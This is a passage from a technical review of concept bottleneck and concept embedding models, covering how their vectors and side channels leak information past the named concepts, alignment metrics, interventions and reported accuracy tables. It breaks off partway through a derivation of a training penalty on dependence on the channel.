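The image models use m = 16. Training is joint and minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + α·L_C(c, p), where L_C is the cross-entropy between the true concepts and the displayed probabilities. The weight α plays the same role as λ in an ordinary joint CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set it to 5 for the bird task and 1 for their other tasks.

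To intervene, a person replaces p with the true value. If the model gave "black wing" a probability of 0.1 and the wing is black, setting p to 1 changes the concept's vector from 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻ to c⁺.

### Two photographs with the same score

In this example, m = 2 and the scoring function adds the numbers in c⁺, subtracts those in c⁻ and applies the sigmoid. The table shows the vectors for "black wing" in two photographs.

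| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Active vector c⁺ | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Inactive vector c⁻ | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.5) |
| Displayed probability | σ(3 − 0.8) = 0.90 | σ(3 − 0.8) = 0.90 |
| Mixture | (1.85, 0.93) | (0.93, 1.85) |
| Mixture after setting p = 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

The user sees 0.90 for both photographs, but a head that subtracts the second number from the first gets 0.92 for A and −0.92 for B. It can then assign them to different species using "black wing" alone. The difference remains after someone confirms that both wings are black, because an intervention chooses between the two vectors without changing their values.

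The concept loss does little to prevent this. With m = 16, the two vectors for a concept contain 32 numbers, and the loss constrains only one weighted sum of them. The vectors can change in 31 independent directions without affecting p. In the image models of 2022, h also had 16 numbers. A leaky ReLU is reversible, so if W⁺ has an inverse, the active vector for a single concept contains all the information in h.

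### Random interventions during training

A CEM's predictions could also fail to depend on its concept probabilities. If c⁺ and c⁻ were equal for some image, the mixture would be the same for every p, and correcting the concept would have no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues discourage this with RandInt, which gives each p a 0.25 chance of being replaced by the true concept value during training. When p is replaced, the head receives the vector that matches the true value, so it can reduce its errors by relying on which vector it receives. The task loss then updates only that vector of the pair.

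In tests on birds, raising RandInt's replacement probability slightly lowered accuracy without interventions but made interventions much more effective. Espinosa Zarlenga later trained CEMs without RandInt on 22 bird concepts and found that correcting concepts did not improve accuracy. With all 112 concepts, corrections improved accuracy slightly.

He interprets RandInt as an indirect way of minimising the task loss when every concept has its true value:

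L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

The match is loose because, with 22 concepts, RandInt replaces five or six on average and almost never all of them. Adding L_int directly to the training loss made the CEM without RandInt respond to corrections and increased training time by about 10%. However, on an incomplete set of face attributes, RandInt made interventions on scalar CBMs less effective, perhaps because a scalar score has no spare capacity and the head learned to rely on it less.

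### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested five tasks with five random seeds each. Three were synthetic, with 3,000 examples per task:

- **XOR** has two yes-or-no concepts, and the label is their exclusive-or.
- **Trigonometry** starts from three hidden numbers. The concepts are their signs, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero.
- **Dot** starts from two random arrows on a plane. Each concept records whether one arrow points broadly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the label is whether the two random arrows point broadly the same way as each other.

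The other two were CUB with all 112 concepts and the 256-class CelebA task with six of the eight attributes that define its label. All the models for a task shared a backbone design, and the concept models used joint training. The hybrid CBM had one score per concept plus enough unnamed units to match the CEM's total of k·m numbers. The network without concepts had the hybrid's architecture but no concept loss. The table gives mean task accuracy in per cent.

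| Task | No concepts | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

In the paper's appendix, the CEM's largest gain over a scalar CBM is about 49 points, on Dot, and its gain over the network without concepts on CelebA is 3.8 points. The main text instead gives these gains as up to 45 points and 5 points.

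On the XOR task, the CEM got 99.2% accuracy, so at least one concept's vector must contain information about the other concept. If each vector depended only on its own concept, the linear head could get at most 75%, the same limit as when it receives the true concept values.

On Dot, the concepts leave out some of the information needed for the task. A head given both true concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy, or 62.5% if it is linear. The CEM scored 22 points above the 75% limit, so it must use details of the arrows that neither concept records. But part of its 49-point gain over the scalar CBMs reflects how badly they trained, since they scored no better than chance, well below the 62.5% limit. On Trigonometry, the soft CBM matched the CEM because a soft score can convey both the sign and the size of a hidden number.

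On CUB, the CEM is 3.7 points more accurate than the network without concepts, while the soft CBM is 0.4 points less accurate. The CEM's lead is larger than the uncertainty between seeds, but the network without concepts was not trained on the concept annotations. Koh and colleagues' multitask network shows that annotations alone can improve an unconstrained network by about a point on CUB. The CEM comparison has no multitask baseline, so some of the 3.7 points may not come from the embeddings. The baseline is also weak. The standard Inception network from 2020 reached 82.5% on CUB, and its joint CBM reached 80.1%, both higher than this CEM.

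The CelebA gain also seems to come mostly from the annotations, since the hybrid CBM, which has no concept embeddings, was only 0.4 points behind the CEM. The six concept labels show how the classes are related, which a network trained only on 256 unrelated class numbers has to learn without them.

The number of concepts had surprisingly little effect on the CEM's accuracy. With a random 28 of the 112 bird concepts, it scored 76.8%, nearly the same as with all 112. The hybrid CBM scored 77.2%. CEMs are therefore practical when annotations are scarce, but the CEM also didn't need most of the named concepts to reach its accuracy.

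### The concept alignment score

All the models had similar concept accuracy, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept alignment score (CAS) to compare how well the models represented concepts. CAS measures whether images with similar vectors for a concept also have the same label for that concept.

For each concept i, the method sorts the test images into ρ clusters by their vectors and computes the homogeneity

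h = 1 − H(C_i | Π_i)/H(C_i),

where C_i is the true concept value and Π_i is the cluster. Suppose half the birds have black wings, and the vectors form two equal clusters, one with 90% black-winged birds and the other with 10%. Before clustering, the uncertainty about black wings is 1 bit. Within each cluster it is 0.47 bits, so h is 0.53. CAS averages h over all concepts and over many values of ρ, and the table gives the results as percentages.

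| Task | No concepts | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Trigonometry | 63.0 | 85.8 | 97.8 | 73.8 | 97.6 |
| Dot | 57.3 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| CUB | 82.1 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 71.7 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

The alignment scores are the main evidence that a CEM can be both accurate and interpretable. The CEM has the highest alignment on three tasks and is close to the best on the other two. On Dot and Trigonometry, the hybrid CBM is as accurate as the CEM but scores more than 20 points lower on alignment.

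However, a vector can have a high CAS and still encode more than its concept. If the black-winged cluster splits into smaller clusters of crows, ravens and blackbirds, every cluster is still entirely black-winged, so the score does not fall. On CUB, each species has a fixed concept profile, so vectors that encoded only the species would score very high on every concept. This probably explains why the network without concepts scored higher than both scalar CBMs there. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that some bird attributes occur mainly in particular species. The score also rises automatically with the number of clusters, since a cluster of one image is always homogeneous.

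*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* also objects that CAS is tuned to CEMs and does not measure how much the concepts help the task during interventions. CAS does not evaluate the label head either, so a model could have perfectly aligned vectors and a head that relies on the species information inside them. Trying to reconstruct the model's predictions from its displayed probabilities alone would test for this more directly.

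Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found species information in the vectors. In a plot of the vectors for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings formed separate groups, and birds of the same species clustered together within each group. They also trained linear classifiers to predict the 84 bird concepts they had withheld. Classifiers using all the vectors from the 28-concept CEM were 94.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% for those using the hybrid CBM's units. They took this as a sign that the CEM's representation was more interpretable. The representation may be more useful for other tasks, but the result also shows that vectors labelled with 28 concepts contain information about many others.

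### What the vectors keep from the image

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used an information-plane analysis to explain the CEM's accuracy. After each stage of training, they estimated I(X;Ĉ), the information the concept layer holds about the image, and I(Ĉ;Y), the information it holds about the label. As training went on, both rose in the CEM and the hybrid CBM, while scalar CBMs tended to lose information about the image. The researchers thought this loss might explain the scalar CBMs' lower accuracy.

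The network without concepts also tended to lose information about the image, yet it was as accurate as the CEM on all three synthetic tasks. Losing image information therefore need not reduce accuracy if the network keeps what matters for the label. The estimates are also uncertain because they depend on how much artificial noise the method adds to the layer and on the number of units. The researchers scaled the noise to the size of the layer to reduce this problem, but layers of such different sizes are still difficult to compare.

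In their interpretation, all the information in a CEM flows through its concepts because the concept labels supervise the whole vector. The same paper describes the extra capacity as "allowing useful input information to pass by". Both descriptions are accurate in a sense, since everything the head receives comes from vectors named after concepts, but the labels supervise only one weighted sum of each vector's entries.

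In 2026, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* measured the excess information in IntCEM, the version trained with more elaborate interventions. On CUB, its oracle impurity, a measure of this excess, was 8.7, the highest of the six model types tested. A soft joint CBM scored 4.7. When a random half of the concepts was removed, IntCEM's impurity rose to 18.3 and the soft CBM's to 13.0. With all concepts included, penalising information about the image reduced IntCEM's impurity to about 6.1 and raised its accuracy from 75.9% to between 77.3% and 77.8%. At least some of the excess information was therefore not needed for accuracy.

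### How CEMs respond to corrections

The intervention results are better evidence that a CEM uses its concepts. On both CUB and CelebA, the CEM's accuracy rose as the researchers corrected more concepts, while the hybrid CBM's barely changed. On CelebA, the CEM gained far more than independent and sequential CBMs did. On CUB, with a complete set of concepts, soft CBMs generally gained more from corrections than the CEM, except when they were trained sequentially.

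The researchers also set concepts to the wrong values, as a careless user might. The CEM tolerated a few such errors better than scalar CBMs, but its accuracy fell as the errors increased. They suggested that the wrong vector still carries information about the task. For example, if someone wrongly set "black wing" to absent in both photographs above, the head would receive (0.5, 0.3) for A and (0.3, 0.5) for B, and could still tell them apart. This protects users from their own mistakes, but it also means the prediction depends on more than the value they set.

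### Later embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, describe CEM vectors as a bypass that lets information reach the label around the concepts and that persists after interventions. Their own model, MixCEM, separates the two kinds of information. Each concept has a fixed active vector and a fixed inactive vector, which are the same for every image, and each of these gets an image-dependent residual:

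c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x),

with the same form for c⁻. H(p) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At p = 0.5, the residual disappears. At p = 0.9, 53% of it remains, and at p = 0.99, 92%. The main purpose is to make interventions work on unusual images, where concept predictions tend to be less certain. On ordinary images with confident predictions, most of the residual still reaches the head.

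The table gives their mean task accuracies, in per cent, over three seeds. The soft CBMs were trained jointly. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and its 143 concepts come from an annotation-free pipeline.

| Task | Unconstrained | Soft CBM | Probabilistic CBM | CEM | IntCEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, all 112 concepts | 71.2 | 71.0 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 76.5 |
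| CUB, a quarter of the concepts | 71.4 | 56.5 | 60.6 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| AwA2, all 85 concepts | 89.2 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 91.1 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| AwA2, a tenth of the concepts | 89.3 | 76.3 | 67.1 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 64.8 | 80.1 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| CelebA | 25.4 | 24.2 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 35.6 |

The CEM beats the unconstrained network on five of the six tasks and is 0.7 points behind on CIFAR-10. Its lead over the soft CBM grows when concepts are missing, from 5.7 points on the full CUB set to 17.9 on the reduced one.

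The probabilistic CBM's results suggest that vectors make up for missing concepts only if they carry details from the individual image that the displayed probabilities leave out. This model also represents concepts with vectors, but *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* describes it as building on vectors that are the same for every image. When the researchers removed most of the AwA2 concepts, its accuracy fell by 18.2 points, while the CEM's fell by 1.0. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled test.

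As with ordinary CBMs, the size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. IntCEM is 2.1 points more accurate than the unconstrained network on CUB in this table, but 16.0 points less accurate than the 91.9% black box in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. IntCEM's accuracy differs by only 2.6 points between the two papers, while the baselines differ by more than 20. Embedding models can match an unconstrained network with a similar backbone, but the CUB results do not show that they match the best available unconstrained network.

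Other work tries to show what the vectors contain. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, found that a CEM trained on the label "contains vegetables" may also represent onions and carrots separately, although nobody labelled them. Their method, Concept Splitting, groups a concept's vectors by whether the CEM predicted the concept present or absent, then trains a sparse autoencoder on each group. Each recurring pattern the autoencoder finds becomes a sub-concept, which a person can name by looking at the images where it is strongest.

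A hierarchical model, HiCEM, is then trained on the new labels. The active vector for "vegetables" is the sum of its sub-concepts' vectors, each weighted by that sub-concept's probability. The probability of "vegetables" is the average of its most likely sub-concept's probability and one minus the probability of the most likely sub-concept of its absence. If onions score 0.8, carrots 0.3 and the most likely sub-concept of absence 0.1, the result is (0.8 + (1 − 0.1))/2 = 0.85. *Digging Deeper* (2026) adds more levels by letting sub-concepts have their own sub-concepts.

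Hill and colleagues report that HiCEMs have competitive accuracy and respond to corrections at both the concept and sub-concept levels. A user can see and correct "onions", which an ordinary CEM would have left inside the vector for "vegetables". But each sub-concept is itself a vector computed from the image, so the label head can still receive different information from two photographs with the same score for onions.

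## Side channels that carry what the concepts leave out

A CEM stores extra information in vectors named after the concepts. A side channel keeps that information in a separate, unlabelled input to the label head. The concept scores can then be plain zeros and ones, and in published comparisons the channel usually recovers most of the accuracy they lose. But it could do so with almost any list of concepts, because the channel can carry enough information to predict the label by itself.

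### A head with two inputs

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give a general form for these designs. One network predicts the concepts c from the input x, another computes the channel z from the same input, and the label head reads both:

p(y|x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z).

The sum runs over all values of c and z. In most designs each network outputs a single value, and the formula reduces to ŷ = f(ĉ, z). CEMs also fit this form, with each concept's pair of vectors as part of z.

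A concept bottleneck model with a side channel z can copy any classifier. If z contains the class scores from an unconstrained network, a linear head can return them unchanged by giving each score a weight of 1 for its own class and setting all other weights, including those on the concepts, to 0. The predictions are then the same whether the concepts are perfect, random or unrelated to the task.

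Even a narrow side channel can let a model ignore its concepts. Eight binary units have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 CUB species its own. A linear head can classify species from such a code for the same reason it can classify them from their concept profiles. Filling a gap in the concepts may take far fewer units. In the eight-species example, one binary unit is enough to separate the twins, whereas identifying all eight species without concepts would take three. Restricting the channel's width therefore limits how far a model can ignore its concepts only if the channel is very narrow.

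### Extra units in the concept layer

The simplest design, the hybrid CBM, adds unlabelled units, z, to the concept layer. Since z has no labels, the task loss has to train it, usually together with the rest of the network.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested an extra unit on their toy task, which has three independent signs, two of them named as concepts. Leakage had already made the model accurate without the unit, so the unit could add little accuracy, but some of the information about the unnamed sign moved from the named scores to the unit. The AUC for predicting that sign from each named score fell from about 0.75 to 0.68 and 0.69, not far above the 0.64 and 0.66 of a model that had all three concepts.

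Their conclusion that the extra unit encoded the missing sign inconsistently may be too harsh. They base it on an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, but an unlabelled unit can encode a sign in either direction, so an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. If ±0.4 is a standard deviation across runs, a typical run had an AUC near 0.1 or 0.9, so the unit probably encoded the missing sign in many runs. In some runs it also seems to have encoded the named signs, which supports their wider point that spare capacity doesn't isolate the missing concept.

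In the 2022 tests of CEMs, the hybrid CBM was much more accurate than the soft CBM on XOR and somewhat more accurate on CelebA, but slightly less accurate on CUB with all 112 concepts.

In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) replaced the extra units with a skip connection that carries the network's own features around the concept layer. One version adds these features to the concept signal, and another concatenates the two. They aimed for accuracy rather than interpretability. On CUB and on ConceptShapes, a synthetic dataset of images with two shapes each, the hybrids were generally more accurate than both a CBM and a standard network, especially with few training images.

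On CUB, though, none of their concept models learned the concepts well. They got at least 15 of the 112 concepts wrong on about half the test images. The hybrids' advantage there may come more from the extra training signal in the annotations than from the concept scores. The comparison didn't include a multitask network, which would have helped separate the two effects.

### A residual fitted to a finished concept model

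In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) add the side channel after training the concept model. They build their hybrid, PCBM-h, in two steps, starting from a frozen network that maps each image to a feature vector h.

1. **Concept model.** A matrix C turns the features into concept scores, and a sparse linear head with weights W turns the scores into class totals, WCh. The researchers then freeze both.
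2. **Residual.** A second linear layer R works directly on the features. Training chooses R to minimise L_Y(WCh + Rh, y), with a penalty on large weights.

Here z is Rh, one number per class. If the concept model scores a photograph of a raven 2.0 for "crow" and 1.8 for "raven", a residual of 0.5 for "raven" corrects the answer. The concept weights are the same as before, and a user can delete R to see how accurate the model is with the concepts alone.

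Ignoring constant terms, the class totals are (WC + R)h, so setting R = V − WC exactly reproduces any linear classifier with weights V. This is the linearity problem again, but here it arises with any number of concepts, even one. On four of the six datasets that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, the baseline was a linear classifier on the same features, so PCBM-h could have matched it whatever the concepts were. Any remaining gap on those datasets must come from training, for example from the penalty on R or from stopping after 10 passes.

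They also found that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the residual changed the prediction mostly when the concept model had low confidence and was wrong. On CIFAR-100, it must have changed the prediction for at least 16% of images, because accuracy rose by 16 points.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) later reported a smaller benefit from a linear residual, tested on datasets where post-hoc CBMs had responded poorly to interventions. Accuracy improved only slightly, and correcting concepts helped no more than before. One would expect this when the two terms are added, because correcting a concept changes WCh but not Rh.

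### Hard concepts with a discrete channel

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) aims to keep hard concept scores without their usual loss of accuracy. It attributes the loss to an insufficient concept set and a concept predictor that is not expressive enough, and proposes a remedy for each.

To make up for missing concepts, they added a discrete side channel, which Sun and colleagues describe as a residual connection between the concept predictor and the label head of a hard CBM. Because the channel is discrete, it cannot pass on degrees of confidence, but a few binary units can still carry a lot of information about the class.

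The other remedy is to predict the concepts in sequence (autoregressively), which adds no side channel. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a species with black wings and a black tail or one with brown wings and a brown tail. A model that draws each hard concept independently will half the time give the head a combination that matches neither species, such as black wings and a brown tail. An autoregressive model that has drawn "black wings" then predicts a black tail. The extra accuracy comes from predicting combinations of concepts correctly, so all the information still passes through named scores.

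Both remedies made hard CBMs nearly as accurate as soft ones on CUB and on a task with hospital records. But the autoregressive CBM in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* was still far less accurate than the black box on CUB.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) link a discrete side channel to the concepts statistically. Their model, Res-SCBM, predicts a logit for each concept and each of 20 unlabelled units, and models all the logits with one joint Gaussian distribution. It draws a sample, converts it to zeros and ones, and passes these to a linear head.

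The joint distribution allows a correction to change the channel too. If μ_c and μ_r are the predicted logits and z_c is the corrected concept logit, the unlabelled logits move to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where Σ_cc holds the covariances among the concepts and Σ_rc those between the unlabelled units and the concepts. With one concept of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5, raising the concept's logit by 3 raises the unlabelled unit's logit by 1.5. If the covariance is zero, the channel stays as it was. The model's full training loss also includes the task loss with every concept corrected, so that the head keeps using the concepts.

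### Weights and rules chosen from the image

Some designs use the channel to determine how the head treats the concepts. In CBM-AUC (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022), z contains a set of unlabelled concepts and a weight for every concept, labelled or not, with the weights recomputed for each image. The class total is the sum of each concept's value times its weight. This gives an ordinary linear explanation, such as "black wing contributed +2", but the same black wing could contribute −2 for another bird, and no labelled concept has to account for the difference.

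The concept memory reasoner (CMR), from 2024, learns a fixed list of logic rules and uses z to pick one for each image. For the species defined by a crest or a striped tail but not both, the list could include

- crest and no striped tail;
- striped tail and no crest.

The selector picks a rule for each bird, and the head checks it against the predicted concepts. The design is attractive because a person can read the whole list of rules in advance. But the selector also receives the image, so it can control the answer through its choice of rule. With only the rules "crest" and "no crest", it can produce a yes for any bird by choosing the rule that is true of it, or a no by choosing the one that is false.

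The deep concept reasoner generates a new rule for each image. Debot and Marra point out that if five concepts are all present, a rule requiring all five gives the same answer as one requiring only the first, or as one that is always true and ignores the concepts. They say models with side channels often match black boxes in accuracy regardless of the concept set, which they expect because the channel removes the limit the concepts impose.

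### Accuracy with and without the channel

The table shows how much accuracy the channel recovers. Figures are accuracy in per cent, except for COCO-Stuff (mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the images containing each object) and the two skin-lesion sets, HAM10000 and ISIC (AUROC). The 2022 rows are of historical interest, since their backbones are weak by later standards. For Res-SCBM, the "without" figure is for the same kind of stochastic CBM with no unlabelled units, and the "with" figure is for a version trained without the loss on corrected concepts, so the channel is the main difference between the two.

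| Model | Dataset and concepts | Without channel | With channel | Unconstrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM-h, 2022 (history) | CIFAR-10, 170 labelled | 77.7 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| PCBM-h, 2022 (history) | CIFAR-10, 206 from CLIP | 83.3 | 87.4 | 88.8 |
| PCBM-h, 2022 (history) | CIFAR-100, 170 labelled | 52.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| PCBM-h, 2022 (history) | CIFAR-100, 527 from CLIP | 60.0 | 69.1 | 70.1 |
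| PCBM-h, 2022 (history) | COCO-Stuff, labelled | 74.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| PCBM-h, 2022 (history) | COCO-Stuff, 822 from CLIP | 75.5 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| PCBM-h, 2022 (history) | CUB, 112 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| PCBM-h, 2022 (history) | HAM10000, 8 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| PCBM-h, 2022 (history) | ISIC, 8 | 73.6 | 80.1 | 82.1 |
| Res-SCBM, 2026 | CUB, 112 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 68.6 |
| Res-SCBM, 2026 | CUB, 22 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
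| Res-SCBM, 2026 | AwA2, 85 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Res-SCBM, 2026 | AwA2, 9 | 68.4 | 91.9 | 92.5 |

With the residual channel, every model comes within about two points of its baseline. Without it, the concept model is 11.1 points behind the original network on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points behind on ISIC, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues are generous in describing the two as comparable everywhere except CIFAR-100.

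The choice of concepts hardly affects accuracy once the model has a residual channel. On CIFAR-100, switching from labelled concepts to CLIP's raised accuracy by 8 points without the channel and by 1.1 with it. On AwA2, cutting the concepts from 85 to 9 lowered the plain model's accuracy by 23.4 points and Res-SCBM's by only 0.7.

The CUB baselines may be unreliable. Marcou and colleagues report 68.6% for the black box on the full CUB task and 64.8% on the version with 22 concepts. A black box doesn't use concepts, so the two figures should agree, but they differ by 3.8 points, more than most of the remaining gaps in the table. Both are also far below the 82.5% that a standard network reached in 2020. With the loss on corrected concepts included, Res-SCBM beat the black box on both tasks, scoring 71.8% and 68.2%, but this is weak evidence of how it would compare with a strong network.

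### Missing information or a weak head

A side channel can raise accuracy by supplying information that the concepts lack, but it can also do so when the concepts are sufficient and the head is too simple to use them. In that case, a better head would solve the problem without any unlabelled input.

A head trained on true concept values helps to tell these apart. On AwA2 with nine concepts, Marcou and colleagues' linear head reached 76.2% accuracy using the true values. Res-SCBM's 91.9% is well above that, so its side channel must supply something that a linear head cannot get from the nine concepts.

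The evidence from CUB with 22 concepts is less clear. The head scored 84.9% from true concept values, more than Res-SCBM's 64.4% or 68.2%. A side channel can also help by compensating for wrongly predicted concepts, and these figures alone could reflect only that. But when the researchers corrected all 22 concepts, the version trained for corrections exceeded 90%, so its channel seems to provide missing information as well.

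The clearest case of a weak head is MNIST-Addition, which Debot and Marra used alongside CelebA. Each example consists of two handwritten digits, the concepts are the digits' values, and the task is to predict their sum. The concepts are complete, but models with simple heads were accurate only when they depended on the side channel.

Those linear heads treat each of the 19 possible sums as a separate yes-or-no question. For a sum of 9, a head has to accept the pairs (0, 9) and (1, 8) and reject (0, 8) and (1, 9). The accepted pairs contain the same digits in the same positions as the rejected ones, so the two sets of pairs have equal total scores and no weights can separate them, as in the XOR problem. A side channel can get around this by carrying combinations such as "0 and 9" as extra inputs.

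A different head would not need the side channel. If the digits are a and b, a linear head can give each candidate sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², which is highest when s = a + b, so choosing the highest score always gives the right answer. Debot and Marra instead supplied the concept memory reasoner with rules from a decision tree, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy while depending almost entirely on the concepts.

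### Confining the channel

Researchers have tried several ways to keep the side channel from replacing the concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) proposed three methods that disentangle the channel, z, from the concepts, c, so that z adds to the information in c instead of repeating it. Ideally, their mutual information, I(z;c), is zero.

Whether disentangling the channel from the concepts lowers accuracy depends on what the channel is for. In the eight-species example, it doesn't have to. The unit that separates the twins can be set by a coin flip for the other four species, which makes it independent of the concepts while still restoring all 25 points. With a linear head on XOR, disentangling eliminates the entire gain. The head needs "crest and no striped tail" as an input, but a disentangled channel isn't allowed to carry it because it is a function of the concepts.

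Debot and Marra make the same argument about rule selection. If the concepts hold all the relevant information and z must be independent of them, the choice of rule becomes effectively random and accuracy collapses. They argue from the structure of the models and do not measure the accuracy loss experimentally. The argument applies only to designs that need the channel to compensate for the limits of their heads. In other designs, a disentangled channel can still carry any amount of information unrelated to the concepts.

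Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead try to turn the channel into concepts. Their incremental residual CBM learns extra directions that capture what the current concepts miss, and they then try to match those directions with additional concepts that people can understand.

The accuracy loss probably comes from imperfect matches between learned directions and named concepts. If a learned direction and the nearest named concept have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the concept captures 0.7², or about half, of the direction's squared length. The model has to discard the rest, represent it with more concepts, or leave it in the side channel. If people have no word for any of what a direction represents, the model can only discard it or leave it in the side channel.

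Another method, from Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), applies dropout to the channel. In the version that Debot and Marra tested, training sets the whole of z to zero for a random share p of batches. On average the head therefore minimises

(1 − p)·L_Y(f(c, z), y) + p·L_Y(f(c, 0), y).

At p = 0 the channel is unrestricted, and at p = 1 the model is an ordinary CBM. In between, the head has to learn to predict from the concepts alone, but dropout doesn't prevent it from using the channel fully when the channel is on. A flexible head can do both. In the eight-species example, it would score 75% with the channel off and 100% with it on, so dropout would neither reduce accuracy nor restrict the channel. A linear head has to use the same concept weights whether the channel is on or off, so it may lose some accuracy.

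Debot and Marra's results on CelebA fit this account. Dropout made predictions less dependent on the channel, as measured by their Sidechannel Independence Score, but only up to the point where accuracy began to fall. They also adapted the approach of Shang and colleagues by giving the concepts and the channel separate totals and training the concepts' total to predict the label by itself. This reduced the dependence only slightly.

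## Tests of whether predictions pass through the named concepts

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's predictions depend on its named concepts. A model with a side channel can classify every bird correctly without using its concepts. A plain CBM has no side channel, but its "black wing" score may respond to the bird's head instead of its wing. Researchers have tested for these problems by replacing an input to the label head, predicting the label from the displayed scores alone, and covering part of the image.

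### Switching off the side channel

Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel by comparing its predictions in two modes. In default mode, the label head receives the concepts and the channel value z that the model computes from the image. In bottleneck mode, it receives the same concepts but a value of z that does not depend on the image, so only the concepts carry information about the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which both modes give the same prediction.

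In the eight-species example, three concepts identify four species and leave the other four in two pairs of twins. Suppose two models predict these concepts perfectly and use a side channel to classify every bird correctly. The "twin model" has a side channel with one binary unit, which is 1 for one twin in each pair and 0 for every other species. Fixing the unit at 0 changes the prediction only for the quarter of birds whose unit was 1, so the SIS is 75%. The "copy model" has a side channel with a three-unit code for the species, and the model's head ignores the concepts. Fixing the code makes the model predict the same species for every bird, which matches its original prediction for one bird in eight, so the SIS is 12.5%.

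No model with perfect accuracy could score above 75% here. If a model's accuracy differs between the two modes by some number of points, its predictions must differ on at least that share of images, so

SIS ≤ 100% − (default accuracy − bottleneck accuracy).

Each point of accuracy that the channel adds therefore lowers SIS by at least one point. The twin model uses its channel only where the concepts are not enough, while the copy model uses its channel for everything, even though the concepts alone would give 75% accuracy.

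The result also depends on the value that replaces z. By default, Debot and Marra use the channel's average over the training images. If z is a vector, this average may be unlike any input the head was trained on, and a prediction may change because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing, which would make the SIS too low.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a score measured on n independent images is likely to be from the true one:

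P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043. A measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 images gives a 95% interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra's example gives 58% to 62%, but an interval that narrow would require about 4,600 images.

Debot and Marra tested five kinds of side-channel model on CelebA and MNIST-Addition. On CelebA, the labels were "male", "young" and "attractive", and the concepts were other facial attributes, which do not fully determine the labels as the concepts in MNIST-Addition do. They thresholded the concept scores at 0.5 and kept the task loss from changing the concept predictor. These precautions limit leakage through the scores, so a low SIS should mostly reflect reliance on the side channel.

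Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS on both datasets. On CelebA, a model must depend on the channel to some extent to be more accurate than its concepts allow. On MNIST-Addition, models with a neural network as their head, such as the CEM in these experiments, could avoid this dependence by computing the sum from the digits. They still depended on the channel, probably because ordinary training does not favour the concepts when the channel can supply the same answer.

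### Penalising dependence on the channel

Debot and Marra also turned the comparison between modes into a training penalty. The model minimises

L_Y + α·L_C + β·D(p, p̄),

where L_C is the concept loss, p and p̄ are the label probabilities in default and bottleneck mode, and D measures how far apart they are. At β = 0 there is no penalty. A very large β forces the two modes to agree, which makes the model behave like a CBM. During this training, the model also learns the fixed value of z that it uses in bottleneck mode.

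A pair of twins shows how the penalty trades accuracy for independence. In bottleneck mode, the head gives each twin a probability of 1/2. In default mode, it gives the correct twin a probability of q. The task loss is −ln q, and one common choice of D, the total variation distance, is q − 1/2. The model therefore minimises

−ln q + β(q − 1/2),

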